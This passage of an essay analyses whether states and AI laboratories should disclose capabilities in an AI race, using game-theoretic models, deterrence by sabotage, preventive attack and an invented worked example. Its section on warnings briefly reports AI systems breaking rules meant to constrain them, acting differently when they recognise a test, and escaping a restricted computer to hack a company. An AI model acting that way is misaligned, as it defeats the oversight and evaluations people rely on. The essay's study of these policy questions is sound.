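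The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. Sputnik fits well enough, since it showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead and led Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite project. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret, did not set off a race. But the paper also uses the missile gap as an example of a race that ignorance made worse. By its own figures, the United States had only 40 intercontinental missiles when it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, so it built most of its eventual thousand after that.

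Nobody has measured *m* for AI. If governments believe that more computing power reliably produces better models, they may think that a small lead will decide the race, and that belief alone could make them cut corners. Both models also treat capability as fixed and assume that each side believes what it learns, so they leave out a rival that copies what it sees or dismisses it as propaganda.

### Correcting exaggerated fears

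A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can start a crash programme as easily as a correct one. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American atomic bomb project, later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

AI makes such mistakes likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that states could act on a rumour that a rival is months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.

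One such fear is that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat these methods even if the AI were extremely capable. A laboratory whose best system had failed at such a problem could say so, but a rival would struggle to tell a real failure from a hidden success, as with the American denials about hunting Soviet submarines.

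The rival might be able to check part of the claim with its own spies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will track American AI closely and argues that American projects are probably not secure enough to prevent it. This makes disclosure less necessary, because Chinese officials may already know roughly how advanced American AI is. It also makes a true disclosure easier to believe.

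### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in their strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres.

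Some disclosure would be essential, because each state has to believe that its rivals could wreck its AI project and has to see how far the others have got. Yet a secret way into a rival's data centre is the kind of capability that Green and Long would advise a state to hide, because the rival could close the gap soon after hearing about it. The threat of a missile strike needs no such disclosure, since everyone knows that a missile can hit a building, but it is unclear whether a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over an AI project.

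Under MAIM, disclosing progress could prevent needless sabotage if a laboratory is less advanced than its rivals fear, but would give them reason to act now if it is more advanced than they realise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

### Making restraint visible

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy. A promise made now may mean little later, because a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about the loss of reputation or money that would restrain it today. Its leaders or their aims may also have changed.

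An expensive gesture would not show a rival that America is restrained. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 30 to a restrained America and 50 to an aggressive America that also hopes to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive America would pay any amount the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state pays only if it breaks its word, such as forfeiting assets held in escrow. But those assets would have to be worth more to the state than world domination, so the escrow would have to be very large.

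The United States could also try to limit the AI itself. Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they could include a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty. To be completely reassured, a rival would have to know that every system it had heard of would obey and that no secret system existed. Neither is easy to prove, and inspectors might learn how to build better models while checking.

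Complete reassurance may not be necessary, however. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.7 chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 0.6 chance that America will get there first, and a 0.8 chance that America would then destroy the rival's independence. Multiplying these gives a 0.34 chance that the rival loses its independence this way. If it would risk an attack only when that chance is above 0.3, persuading it to lower its last estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 would be just enough to prevent one. If the rival were certain that AI could give a decisive advantage and that America would get there first, America would have to bring the last estimate below 0.3, which would be much harder.

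Whether visible restraint helps also depends on how the rival wants to respond to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other side does, so proof that America was holding back would only show China that it could win by racing.

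Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that neither side would race if it trusted the other to hold back. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even fairly weak evidence that the rival will hold back would be enough to justify doing the same.

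These conclusions differ largely because of how dangerous each side thinks racing is. If racing carried a 30% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma would be worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each side would then race only if it expected the other to. Evidence that racing is dangerous could therefore encourage cooperation more than a promise of good behaviour would.

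Katzke and Futerman think states could detect a secret race, because the largest AI projects need huge data centres that satellites can see. They admit this could change if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power. A leader could also share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

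### Showing that it can be done

A laboratory that announces an advance tells its rivals that the advance is possible. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build one, and American spending rose until the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of national output in 1944. If someone had published the right figure in 1940, other governments might have started serious programmes earlier.

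News of this kind reveals both who is ahead and which approach works, so money and effort become more likely to produce success. In the model's terms, this raises *m*, and public knowledge is most dangerous when *m* is high. A laboratory is therefore probably safer publishing how well its system performs than how it achieved that performance.

Performance figures could still provoke a crash programme. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Some of the doubters in China might invest in other designs. Clear proof that language models were leading to superintelligence would give them a reason to stop exploring alternatives and follow the Americans.

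A government may hope that a big enough lead will make its rivals give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, partly supports this. It finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader. But it also finds that when hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. The Soviet Union did not give up after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952, and tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1953.

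### The temptation to attack first

A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader by force. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a state might do this. The decision depends on what shift in power the state expects, how well an attack would work, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with the leader is inevitable.

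*Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), quotes the conclusion that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. It is smaller if they expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind would have time to catch up.

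An official disclosing a lead should therefore be careful about what else the disclosure implies. A report that American models score higher on tests than Chinese ones is not very alarming, but one that American AI is rapidly improving itself, with no sign of slowing, suggests that China may never catch up. Rendall and colleagues think the second kind of evidence would make an attack especially likely. METR's finding about faster progress at Anthropic is slight evidence of this kind, though it is far from showing that any country is about to gain a decisive advantage.

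*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND study, found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leading country may therefore be the more likely attacker, and a country that publicizes how quickly it is catching up may be in more danger than a leader that announces its lead.

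Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a rival would attack: many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme it targeted, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But disclosure could weaken the first reason, because evidence strong enough to make leaders take the safety of advanced AI seriously might also persuade them that the technology is worth fighting over.

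Silence carries some risk because a large AI project is hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a rival's spies can steal the project's results, the rival keeps up and the project gains little, but if they can't, the rival may attack. Their argument rests on the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which other scholars dispute.

A state can reduce this danger by making an attack less useful. RAND researchers suggest spreading AI work over several protected data centres, so that destroying a few would not stop it. This resembles burying missiles in concrete, and the state would want its rival to know about the protection. AGI Rideout, a later RAND strategy, is also based on resilience. But a well-protected project also looks more like preparation for a conflict and would be harder to stop under a MAIM agreement.

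### When a warning looks like a trick

Evidence that AI is hard to control could make a rival more cautious without showing that the rival is losing. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

If an American laboratory warned that a new kind of AI system was hard to control, it would gain if the warning slowed its Chinese competitors, even if the warning were false. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance that the system is hard to control at 0.3. They think the laboratory would publish a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. After the warning, they should raise their estimate only to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.39.

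Rivals will be even more suspicious if the warning comes with demands that fall mainly on them. The chip limits proposed in Amodei's September essay made the essay easy for Chinese state media to dismiss. A laboratory would be more persuasive if it slowed its own work first and the rival could see that it had.

Sharing the test itself is better still. If the laboratory handed over the tasks, the software that surrounds the model during the test, and the scoring rules, Chinese researchers could run the test on their own system. As with the coded locks, they would not need to trust the Americans' motives. If they expect to see the failure eight times in ten when the danger is real and one time in twenty when it is not, seeing it raises their estimate from 0.39 to about 0.91.

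A good test result would tell Chinese researchers much less than a bad one. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently because of it. Researchers whose model passed might decide that only American systems had the problem and speed up development.

Disclosing an AI control failure can reveal more than intended. A report that a model escaped from a restricted computer shows that the model is good at hacking, so the report could speed up the AI race as well as discourage it. A detailed account of what provoked the failure could also help an attacker manipulate the system. A laboratory could avoid much of this by demonstrating the problem on an older model that anyone can download, if the problem appears there too.

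Outside researchers could run the same test on both countries' models and publish only whether the failure occurred. METR has already carried out a brief independent investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the findings of a team that included Chinese and American researchers, although both governments would worry about what the team's members might learn.

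### One capability, four choices

Suppose Arden and Borland, the rivals in the island example, now have AI laboratories. Arden is about a year ahead because its laboratory has built a system that does much of its research. The system cannot break into the computers that control Borland's missiles, but Borland's leaders have heard that it can. Arden wants to remove this fear without helping Borland build the same system.

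Arden could stay silent. It could send an envoy to explain privately what the system can and cannot do, without offering evidence. It could give partial proof by letting researchers from a third country try the system on practice networks that Borland had designed. The researchers would report the results to both governments but would not see how the system worked. Or Arden could publish everything, including the design.

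Suppose Arden would lose 100 from an attack on its data centres, 20 from a rushed and dangerous programme in Borland, and 10 if Borland copied the system within a year. The table gives invented probabilities for these outcomes. More than one can happen, so Arden adds up the expected losses.

| Choice | Attack | Rushed programme | Copying | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6% | 50% | 10% | 17 |
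| Private notice | 5% | 45% | 15% | 15.5 |
| Partial proof | 2% | 35% | 25% | 11.5 |
| Full publication | 1% | 50% | 90% | 20 |

An envoy's assurance would do little to change Borland's beliefs, because he would say the same thing if Arden's AI system could attack Borland's missiles. Publishing the system's full details would be most convincing, but it would give away Arden's lead and show every other country what to build. Partial proof works best here because Borland chooses the test and learns little about the system's design. However, Arden could still hide a more dangerous system or instruct this one to perform badly.

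The result depends most on how Borland reacts to the true part of the report. The researchers would confirm that Arden's AI is speeding up Arden's research, and Borland might find this more frightening than the rumour. If partial proof raised the chance of an attack above 6%, private notice would be better than partial proof, and above 7.5%, even silence would be better.

Arden should also check that Borland believes the rumour. If Borland had never heard it, silence might carry only a 1% chance of attack, a 10% chance of a rushed programme and a 10% chance of copying. The expected loss would then be 4, and Arden would do better to say nothing.
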